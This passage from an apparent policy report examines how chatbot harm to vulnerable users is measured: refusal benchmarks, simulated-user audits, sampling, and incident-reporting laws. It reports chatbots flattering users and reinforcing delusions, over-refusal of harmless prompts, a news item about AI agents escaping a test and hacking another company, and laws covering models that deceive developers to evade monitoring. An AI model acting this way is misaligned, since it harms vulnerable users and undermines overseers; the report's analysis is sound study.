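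A company's incentive to protect its reputation by investing in safety also depends on the chance that neglect will be discovered. If a company saves $200 million a year by neglecting safety and would lose $5 billion if this became known, neglect pays unless the yearly chance of exposure is above 4%. Exposure is likely when a change is as obvious as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI had to withdraw within days, but much less likely when the harm happens slowly and in private.

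Customers may also blame the industry rather than one company. Gioino compares Anthropic's warnings about AI with airlines' early safety advertising. By the 1930s, airlines avoided advertisements that showed mountains, night flights or maintenance work, because these might remind people of crashes. A security expert quoted in the article says that the industry permanently stopped using the word "safe" after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, which killed 270 people. Gioino thinks a company that keeps talking about AI safety risks making the public afraid of every AI company, including itself.

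If she is right, companies have less reason to compete openly on safety. But airlines can leave it out of their advertising because crashes are public and governments investigate them. If chatbot companies stopped discussing safety, people would lose one of their few sources of information about it, even if that source is biased.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have softened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The Future of Life Institute says that some of them made their commitments depend on what competitors do. This suggests that the companies value a reputation for caution less than keeping up with competitors, at least when caution means something as expensive as a pause.

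### What safety ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected public information and survey answers, and seven outside experts graded the companies. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) followed, each with a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

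These grades cover much more than chatbot behaviour. The experts considered whether companies protect whistleblowers, publish safety plans and support outside research. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe. These are reasonable things to care about, but readers cannot learn from them which chatbot is less likely to reinforce a delusion. As eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out, the scores are not a certification of how safely individual models perform in use.

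Severe harm to users affects the overall score mainly through an indicator on major safety incidents, one of nine in the area called "Current Harms". The six areas count equally towards that score. If the experts had also weighted the nine indicators equally, the incident record would have determined about 2% (1/9 × 1/6) of a company's score. Going from an F to an A on incidents would then have added only 0.07 points, compared with the 0.38 points that separated Anthropic from OpenAI. But the experts could choose their own weights, and documented harms lowered the grades of several companies that did well on standard tests.

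The incident record depends on public reports, so it misses the same harms the news misses. It lists incidents, including violent crimes in which ChatGPT allegedly played a part, but doesn't adjust for the number of users, so a company as widely used as OpenAI looks worse.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that psychosis, self-harm and wrongful deaths linked to AI are often hard to measure, attribute or compare across companies, and that its reliance on tests and documented incidents probably understates harm. It also can't check what companies report about themselves, and only five of the nine companies answered its survey.

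Other ratings test the models directly. On 1 December 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched an index intended to help organisations choose a model. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that a model scores well by refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. Counting both prevents a model from scoring well by refusing everything. One test also checks whether refusals hold up against common tricks for getting around them.

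The firm started with harms that nearly everyone condemns and that its industry partners were most worried about, such as help with cyberattacks. It plans to cover sycophancy later. In the current version, a chatbot could get a perfect score and still tell the man with the licence plates every evening that he had made an important discovery. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a different tracker, which compares how models behave as autonomous agents. That comparison is important for a company that lets AI operate its computers, but it doesn't measure what chatbots do to vulnerable users.

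A rating that customers take seriously will give companies a reason to improve whatever it measures. If it mostly measures refusals, a developer with a fixed safety budget may move staff away from reducing its model's flattery, because customers can't see the difference and its score won't fall. The rating could then measure refusals accurately and still increase users' risk of severe harm.

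## Which tests and measurements would reveal rare severe harm?

The refusal tests behind many safety ratings count how often a model turns down harmless requests and answers dangerous ones. They are cheap to run and anyone can repeat them, but they would miss what happened to the man with the licence plates, because all his messages looked harmless.

### How refusal tests developed

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about the best way to gut a fish, and 200 unsafe counterparts. With its original system prompt, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. A model from the French company Mistral refused hardly any of them, but it also complied with even the worst of the unsafe prompts. Testing only the safe prompts would have made it look like the best of the group.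 With a system prompt telling it to be careful, the Mistral model gave fewer unsafe answers but fully refused about 10% of the safe prompts.

Within a year, XSTest had become too easy. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3 could properly answer nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts. The researchers used one model to rewrite dangerous requests as harmless ones and three others to remove any that still seemed harmful, which left 80,000 prompts. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of them. That doesn't mean it refused close to 73% of ordinary requests, because the researchers designed the prompts to provoke refusals.

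Later tests added conversations. In one language lesson from *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), a model follows several instructions and then refuses a safe one.

Results from Al Hasan and Biswas show why testers should report both error rates. These are four of the models they ran on OR-Bench:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
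| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

DeepSeek would look best to someone who saw only the first column, because it refused the fewest harmless prompts, but it gave unsafe answers to nearly a third of the harmful ones. Llama and Qwen would look almost identical to someone who saw only the second column, although Llama refused 14 times as many harmless prompts as Qwen.

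Researchers disagree about how closely the two errors are related. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation across 21 models (−0.03). But in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models through 56 tests and found that models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Cui and colleagues had found the same in 32 models, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

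Much of this disagreement may come from one model, Airavata, which refused far more harmless prompts than any other model Al Hasan and Biswas tested, yet still gave many unsafe answers. Without Airavata, their published OR-Bench figures give a correlation of about −0.40, so models that refused more harmless prompts tended to give fewer unsafe answers. With only 20 models left, this could still be chance, but it agrees with the larger studies. Most developers therefore seem to face a trade-off, though Qwen did well on both measures.

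Desai and colleagues found that different refusal tests often ranked models quite differently. Across the study's tests of refusal, reasoning and comprehension, those that shared a format, such as multiple choice, tended to agree more than those meant to measure the same thing.

AI companies now often report both how often their models refuse harmless requests and how often they give undesirable answers to harmful ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the model improved on its predecessor in both. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Its over-refusal rate alone would not have shown that decline.

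A model can also score well on refusal tests and still respond badly to distressed people. Anthropic found very low over-refusal in Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but worse responses than before in some discussions of suicide and self-harm. It says it largely dealt with these and some child safety problems by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat website. Companies that build products on the models don't automatically get that prompt.

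Improvements can be just as hard to see when a rating covers only one kind of request. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, compares two versions of GPT-5, released seven weeks apart, on deliberately difficult examples. The score for handling requests about violent crime rose only from 0.78 to 0.83, while the score for emotional reliance on the chatbot rose from 0.51 to 0.98. The score for mental health conversations rose even more, as described earlier.

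### Tracking refusals from outside

Outsiders can monitor refusals without seeing anyone's private conversations. AI Watchman, the system that asks models to repeat Wikipedia text every two weeks, uses a fixed version of each article, so if a model starts refusing a passage it used to repeat, a change in the text can't be the reason. The results appear on a public website, where readers can click on a topic to see the replies.

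Dai and colleagues noticed changes in refusals that no company had announced. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more material about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing material about medication abortion, around the time that Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who send the drugs by post. The researchers don't know whether the events were connected, but a journalist could question the company about such a change.

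AI Watchman tests models by having them repeat encyclopedia articles, so it can't detect flattery. Testers could adapt this approach to severe harm by running a fixed set of long conversations every two weeks instead and publishing how the replies change.

### Simulating vulnerable users

Researchers can't ethically expose people with psychosis to a chatbot that might reinforce their delusions, so they use other models to simulate these users. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SIM-VAIL. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of being abandoned. Each also had one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or finding support for a risky plan. For each of the 30 combinations,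 a simulated user had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total.

One of these simulated users closely resembles the man with the licence plates. According to the supplement to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, this user was instructed to describe coincidences in a way that invited the chatbot to treat them as meaningful, without saying it wanted its suspicions confirmed. None of the simulated users was allowed to ask for explicit methods of self-harm or violence, so the chatbots seldom had an obvious reason to refuse.

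*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) used fewer but longer conversations, half of them on the public ChatGPT website. Research assistants copied each message by hand between ChatGPT and the simulated user. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) created 2,160 scenarios from 18 reported cases of harm by varying details such as the person's age and income.

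| | Weilnhammer and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues | Archiwaranguprok and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 30 profiles | Kimi K2 with 14 opening prompts | Prepared messages for 2,160 scenarios |
| Conversations | 810 | 56 | 8,640 |
| Length | Up to 10 exchanges | 20 exchanges | About 18 exchanges on average |
| Chatbots | Nine from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 and Euryale |
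| Judges | Claude models, with GPT-5.2 as a check | Two research assistants and GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini |
| Clinician check | 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings | None | A researcher with a background in psychology checked some scenarios |

In SIM-VAIL, the judge rated how concerning each chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10. Ratings were highest with simulated psychosis and mania, and lowest with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02, and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

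Ratings also got worse as conversations went on, which a test of single prompts would miss. Some of this may have come from the simulated users, which were instructed to push the chatbot towards a failure. But when the researchers replaced a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue, the later replies were safer too, and the difference was still there five exchanges later.

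The chatbot with the best score came from the same company as the simulated user and the judge. To check for favouritism, the researchers tested it again with GPT-5 in both roles, and its score nearly doubled to 1.9, where lower is better. They conclude that this rules out favouritism as the reason for its lead because 1.9 still beats GPT-5's 3.02, but that 3.02 comes from the original test, with Claude as judge. A fairer check would have used GPT-5 to judge both chatbots.

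The clinicians only partly agreed with the automated judge. A clinician's rating correlated with the judge's at 0.49, and with another clinician's rating of the same exchange at 0.41. If 0.41 is the reliability of one clinician's rating, even a perfect judge would correlate with that rating at only about √0.41, or 0.64. The judge therefore did fairly well, but error in the ratings could explain a company's small lead over a rival. The clinicians found the simulated conversations believable, and judged only 1% clearly artificial.

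Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT behaved differently on its website than through the API, the connection that software uses to send requests to a model. Through the API, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions or escalating the drama. GPT-5 did slightly better through the API than on the website. SIM-VAIL used only APIs, so it may have exaggerated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai than through the API without a system prompt.

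On the website, GPT-4o displayed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. The two models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start and GPT-5 mostly near the end, when the simulated user was in more serious trouble. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of flattery per reply. In one conversation, the simulated user kept typing while reporting an ambulance ride and then arrival at hospital, and GPT-5 responded as if this were normal.

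Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October 2025 with an earlier test from mid-August. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October that ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's name in the API hadn't changed. GPT-4o's results stayed about the same, so a change in the testing method probably doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI's own scores for mental health conversations rose sharply over the same period. Testers should therefore date the safety scores they publish and repeat the tests.

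Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' judge rated 37% of replies as making the user's situation worse. That figure is hard to trust because the judge rated each reply without the earlier conversation, and a reply like "That sounds like a good plan" could be fine or terrible depending on the plan.

None of these percentages measures how often harm happens to real users. When the University of Oxford announced SIM-VAIL, it explained that the results don't show this because the researchers had deliberately put the chatbots under pressure. The tests can show that one chatbot handles a difficult conversation better than another, but not how many people have such conversations.

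### What a transcript can't show

Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argue that even a perfect test of chatbots' replies would miss part of the harm. Two people can write similar messages while one is calm and the other is becoming dangerously agitated. Psychiatrists know that some of their highest-risk patients say the least, and that some patients who seem out of touch with reality when they speak pose no danger. Someone can also get worse even if the chatbot writes nothing obviously unsafe, for example because they stay up all night talking to it.

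They therefore want researchers to study the user as well as the conversation text. After a conversation, participants could report how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their belief and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers could also ask how they slept that night. To study severe harm, researchers could ask patients to donate their transcripts and allow them to be linked to hospital admissions, medication changes and episodes of self-harm.

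The tests are also short compared with the cases that worry clinicians. SIM-VAIL stops after ten exchanges. Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI, exchanged more than 3,000 messages with ChatGPT about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. Morrin and colleagues suggest running some much longer conversations to check whether short ones predict their results. OpenAI has tested conversations of up to 40 turns about suicide and self-harm, and the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversations got longer. The October version did better in long conversations.

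Transcripts are still useful despite this argument. A company can change what its chatbot writes but has little control over whether a user is already ill, so it needs to know which replies are dangerous. But higher scores from a judge model don't by themselves show that the new replies have reduced psychosis.

### Estimating harm from real conversations

Simulations can't show how often dangerous conversations happen. A company could estimate this from its own records, but reading a random sample would be inefficient. Suppose 8,000 of its 100 million monthly conversations are dangerous. Reviewers who read 11,000 chosen at random should expect to find about one.

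Two-stage sampling is more efficient. An automatic detector first divides the conversations into a small suspicious group and a large unsuspicious one. People then review a random sample from each, and analysts scale up the results. Suppose the detector flags 100,000 conversations:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100,000 | 99,900,000 |
| Reviewed | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Found harmful | 80 | 0 |
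| Estimated total | 8,000 | 0 |
| 95% uncertainty | 6,300 to 9,700 | Up to about 30,000 |

The best estimate is 8,000 harmful conversations. But by the rule of three, up to 3 in 10,000 unflagged conversations could be harmful, which would add 30,000. The company knows fairly well how many harmful conversations its detector caught, but very little about how many it missed.

Reviewing more flagged conversations wouldn't lower the upper bound on harmful conversations in the unflagged group. To get that bound down to 1,000, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 unflagged conversations without finding a harmful one. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of work. One harmful conversation in the original sample of 10,000, or one harmless conversation mislabeled as harmful, would add 9,990 to the estimate and more than double it.

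Reviewers could save time by concentrating on conversations that the detector nearly flagged. They would still have to sample the others and weight each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. For example, a conversation with a 1 in 100 chance of selection would count as 100.

A company that publishes only the number of flagged conversations can mislead people who compare chatbots. If two chatbots each have 10,000 harmful conversations, but one company's detector catches 80% of them and the other's catches 40%, the first chatbot will look twice as dangerous.

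Reviewers might also miss harm that is spread over many conversations. On any one evening, the man with the licence plates might only have discussed a few numbers and received a compliment. Sampling users and reviewing several weeks of each person's conversations would make more sense. Even then, reviewers would be judging transcripts and would need follow-up to find out whether anyone was hurt.

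### Forecasting rare behaviour

A company may also want to know about rare failures before it releases a model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Erik Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict what will happen over many more requests than anyone has tested. The method estimates the probability that each test prompt will produce a particular kind of bad answer. This is more informative than checking one answer per prompt, because a prompt with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad answer will usually look safe when tried once.

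They then look at the prompts most likely to produce a bad answer, and measure how quickly the highest probability rises as the number of prompts grows. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a bad answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the pattern continues, the worst of a million will have a 1 in 10 chance. They found that such forecasts could work for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

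The forecast depends heavily on the pattern continuing. If the highest probability rises fivefold instead of tenfold for each tenfold increase in prompts beyond 1,000, the worst prompt in a million will have only about a 1 in 80 chance. The test prompts also have to resemble what people will send. A company that tested only office workers' questions would learn little about how its model responds to people who think their neighbours are spying on them.

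Testers could also break a rare event into steps that are each common enough to measure. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations involves a possible delusion, the chatbot strongly endorses the delusion in 1 in 50 of those, and 1 in 100 of those endorsements leads to severe harm. Multiplying these rates gives one severe harm per 5 million conversations. Simulations could help estimate the second rate. Estimating the third requires following up with real people, and researchers know least about it. If each of the three rates could be wrong by a factor of two, the result could be wrong by a factor of eight.

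Both methods predict dangerous replies better than they predict injuries. Sending a model the same request a million times can show how often it gives a bad answer, but two people who receive that answer may react very differently.

### A public scorecard

A parent or corporate buyer would need several of these measurements to compare chatbots. A useful public scorecard might contain:

| Measurement | What to publish |
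|---|---|
| Refusal errors | Harmless requests refused and harmful requests answered unsafely, side by side |
| Long conversations | How often the chatbot reinforces delusions, encourages dependence or mishandles suicidal thoughts, by type of user and length of conversation |
| Severe harm | Deaths, psychotic episodes and serious self-harm to which the chatbot contributed, per million users a year, with a total weighted by severity |
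| Uncertainty | A range for every figure, and the number of events behind it |
| Detector error | The share of harmful conversations the detector misses, the share of its alarms that are false, and how many unflagged conversations people reviewed |
| Follow-up outcomes | What happened to a sample of users, and how many the researchers couldn't trace |

Companies or outside testers could publish the first two soon, because suitable tests already exist. Severe harm would be the hardest to measure. At the invented rates used earlier, researchers who followed 10,000 users of each model for a year should expect fewer than one severe harm with Model A and about four with Model B. They would also have to estimate how many of those people would have become ill without the chatbot. For some years, the entry for severe harm might have to be a very wide range.

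The severity weights would need to be public too. Suppose that, per million users, one chatbot contributes to two deaths and ten psychotic episodes a year, and another to one death and 40 episodes. If a death counts as 100 points of harm and an episode as ten, the first chatbot looks better, with 300 points against 500. If an episode counts as only two points, the second looks better, with 180 against 220. The separate counts should also be published, so that readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

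These measurements would involve reading some very private conversations. The 10,000 unflagged conversations in the example come from people who have given no reason for anyone to review their chats. An automated first review could reduce how much humans read, as in the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations. For research that links transcripts to health records, Morrin and colleagues recommend informed consent, collecting as little data as possible, storing names separately and strictly limiting access.

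Consent would protect users, but it could bias the results, since someone who believes people are watching him is unlikely to hand over his messages. Suppose 60% of all users agree to take part, but only 20% of those who become psychotic do. The study would then find only a third of the true rate. Researchers could partly check for this by comparing participants with anonymous hospital statistics.

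Companies would have reasons to improve their scores without making their chatbots safer. They could train a model on a public list of test prompts until it passed, so testers need new prompts and some secret ones. Simulated users can help supply new prompts because they can write different messages each time. A company could also make its detector less sensitive to flag fewer conversations, which is another reason to review unflagged ones. Or it could have its chatbot turn away anyone who seems distressed, which is one reason to follow up with users as well as grade replies.

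Companies shouldn't audit themselves, although they would have to supply the data. Academics are more independent, but they usually can't see the conversations and may have ties to the industry. Microsoft's AI division paid for SIM-VAIL's clinician ratings and employs one of the study's lead researchers, and the study didn't include Microsoft's Copilot. These ties are public and don't make the results wrong, but a scorecard that influences what people buy should come from researchers with fewer of them.

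A regulator or public health body could choose the auditor and pay it from a fee charged to all large chatbot companies, so that no company could pick a lenient auditor. The auditor would decide which conversations to sample and would test, without warning, the website or app that customers use. A separate health research body could link transcripts to medical records, so that neither the company nor the auditor would see a patient's full history. Companies would probably object to the cost and to outsiders seeing their data, and few would volunteer if their competitors could stay out.

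## What would incident reporting have to record?

Governments can require companies to disclose harms they wouldn't report voluntarily. An *incident report* is a structured record of an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Tests and samples can show how often something goes wrong, whereas an incident report describes one case in enough detail for others to learn from it. Somebody can file a report only if they notice the harm, connect it to a chatbot and know where to send the report.

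Suppose the man with the licence plates stops sleeping, accuses his employer of having him followed and spends 12 days in a psychiatric hospital. His sister reads the conversations on his phone and thinks the chatbot made him worse. Several governments now have laws on reporting AI incidents, but most of these laws wouldn't require anyone to report this one.

### What the laws require

Three American states have laws on incidents involving *frontier models*, meaning models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York adopted the same definitions when it amended the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis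 Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The third was the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which takes effect on the same day, though many of its duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act has a separate rule on serious incidents. California has two laws on *companion chatbots*, SB 243 and SB 1119, which cover systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time.

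| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | What the public can see | Would the man's episode count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent risks | An anonymised yearly summary from January 2028 | No |
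| Illinois act | Frontier developers | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent risks | An anonymised yearly summary by January 2029 | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death, serious harm to health and certain other harms | 15 days, or 10 days for a death | No individual reports | Only if the chatbot is a high-risk system |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbot companies | None, because it requires a yearly count of crisis referrals | Yearly from July 2027 | The reported data | No |
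| California SB 1119 | Anyone who chooses to | A risk to a child, or a consumer's complaint | None | Summaries of safety audits, not of incidents | Only as a voluntary complaint |

In the three state laws on frontier models, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this results in death or bodily injury.
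- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A *catastrophic risk* must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

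The man's psychotic episode doesn't fit any of these. Nobody tampered with the model, it didn't deceive its developer, and a chatbot that flatters its user isn't out of control in the usual sense. If he had died, the developer could still have argued that the chatbot was working normally. Even a thousand such episodes would probably not qualify as a catastrophe, because they would have happened in separate conversations and flattery isn't one of the three listed kinds of conduct.

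Definitions like these determine which incidents a state counts. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. A state official said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the news site Mission Local.

The reports would also contain little that a safety researcher could use. Each state's form has to cover the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A developer could complete the form without identifying the version of the model or explaining what happened to the victim. Members of the public can also submit reports, but the agencies only have to review the ones from developers. All three states exempt individual reports from public-records requests, so outsiders will have to rely on the yearly summaries.

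*Under-reporting* occurs when an event that meets a reporting rule doesn't reach the body that collects reports. This may already be happening under SB 53. At a hearing in August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local. But even perfect compliance would not bring the man's case to the state's attention, because the law doesn't cover it.

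### Serious harm under the EU's rule

By July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). China's rule requires companies to report illegal content to the government, and a chatbot's praise for a theory about licence plates would not normally be illegal.

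The EU's definition of a serious incident comes much closer. It includes an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, and doesn't limit this to physical health. A psychotic episode that puts someone in hospital for 12 days could qualify. A provider has to report an incident once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one.

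Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants, and a general chatbot doesn't automatically count as one. Another part of the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, which may matter more for products like ChatGPT. Article 73 was originally due to apply from August 2026, along with many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, but the European Commission later proposed delaying some of those duties.

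Both the EU and the American deadlines depend on what the company knows. SB 53, for example, gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. A company that never follows up with its users may never discover that one of them went to hospital, and so would never have to report it. A short deadline doesn't help unless the company also has a duty to look for incidents, or a hospital or relative has somewhere to report them.

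### What the companion chatbot laws count

California's *SB 243* applies to people of all ages. From 1 July 2027, companies will have to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, including how many times they referred users to crisis services, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

That count measures how often a safeguard ran. Suppose two chatbots each have 10,000 users who express suicidal thoughts in a year. The first gives a helpline number to 9,000 of them, and also to 91,000 people who were writing crime fiction or essays on *Hamlet*. The second gives it to 6,000 of its at-risk users and 4,000 others. The first company would report 100,000 referrals and the second 10,000.

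Someone could read the larger number as a sign of better protection or of a more dangerous chatbot. Neither number would show how many people at risk received no referral, whether anyone called the helpline or what happened to them afterwards. The man with the licence plates would not add to either number, since he never mentioned suicide. People make a similar mistake when they treat a count of refusals as a measure of safety.

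SB 1119, also known as Adam's Law, concerns children. According to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin in July 2027. They expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as products sold as companions.

The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies that allow children on their chatbots to give outsiders a way to report a risk to a child's safety. These reports go to the company, which has no duty under that provision to pass them on to the state. By January 2028 the attorney general must also set up a channel for consumers' complaints about companion chatbots. The wording doesn't limit these complaints to cases involving children, so the man's sister may eventually be able to file one. But the law doesn't specify what information the form should collect or require the attorney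 general to publish the results.

SB 1119 does more to preserve evidence. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years in a form that others can use. The law also requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from giving children excessive praise or flattery. But a delusion without a risk of self-harm wouldn't trigger the record-keeping duty, even if the chatbot's flattery had reinforced it for months.

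Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve require companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help, and several also cover other dangers, such as eating disorders or severe emotional crises. These protocols may protect people, but running one doesn't create a record of what happened to the user.

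California may widen its rules on frontier models. In November 2026 the state published recommendations that include expanding safety incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These proposals focus mainly on catastrophic risks. California also still has to choose how to sort information about incidents, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53. The American Medical Association has asked Congress for measures better suited to the man's case. According to MedCity News' *AMA Calls on Congress to Improve Safeguards for AI Mental Health Chatbots*, its recommendations include continuing safety monitoring and reports of adverse events, the medical term for harm that follows a treatment.

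### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system by seven design choices. The last column of this table adds an example of how a government could apply each choice to severe mental health harm from chatbots.

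| Design choice | Options | Example for chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents, or holding someone accountable | Learning, with a separate route for complaints and penalties |
| Who sends and receives reports | Users, victims, other people, companies, employees, governments | Users, relatives, clinicians and companies report to a public health body |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
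| How far the danger has gone | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Harm and near misses |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for companies, voluntary for everyone else |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, so that investigators can ask questions |
| What happens next | Sharing information, public disclosure, audits or regulatory action | Share the lessons, publish totals and audit companies that seem to miss cases |

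A reporting system's goal affects most of its other design choices. A pilot or an engineer may admit a mistake if the aim is to prevent the next one, but not if the admission leads to a fine. Wei and Heim found that few systems in practice aim both to prevent incidents and to punish them, and suggested that governments could create two separate systems. SB 53 combines reporting with penalties of up to $1 million for large developers, but the penalties apply only to failing to report an incident.

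A model that tends to endorse delusions is a hazard, which becomes a situation when someone who is developing a delusion starts using the model. If the chatbot tells him that his neighbours are spying on him, but his sister gets him to a doctor before he is harmed, that is a near miss. If he ends up in hospital, it is a harm event. Reports of near misses could reveal a dangerous model earlier than reports of harm, but there would be far more of them, and someone would have to judge what might have happened.

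Collecting reports from several kinds of people can fill in missing information. Wei and Heim describe an emergency department study in which healthcare staff identified the most new incidents, but patients, families and hospital risk managers found others. Pesticide poisoning has an especially wide reporting network of farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and several government agencies. Each may know only part of what happened, as families and companies may in chatbot cases.

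Aviation shows how complete reporting can become. A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that the Federal Aviation Administration's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. One central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Staff of the agency's air traffic organisation supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that other sources had also submitted. The agency runs eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians.

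Drug safety systems miss much more. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. In the middle half of the studies, the figure ranged from 82% to 98%. If the same percentages applied to chatbots, 40 reports could represent about 670 harms at the median, and between about 220 and 2,000 across that range.

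The two industries differ partly because a crew can often see or hear a bird strike, and a mechanic may find the remains. A side effect can look like an ordinary illness, and the doctor who treats it may not know everything the patient has taken. Severe harm from a chatbot is more like a side effect in this respect.

Drug regulators deal with that uncertainty by requiring reports before the cause is known. In the United States, drug companies must report side effects that are both serious and unexpected within 15 days, whether or not they think the drug was responsible. Regulators can then look for patterns that no single doctor or company would see. If chatbot companies had to report only harms they had caused, they could reasonably leave out nearly every case of psychosis, since almost none comes with proof that a chatbot was responsible. The drug system also has different forms for different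 kinds of reporter, which would make sense for chatbots because a grieving parent can't be expected to know what a model version is.

### When one model attracts more delusion reports

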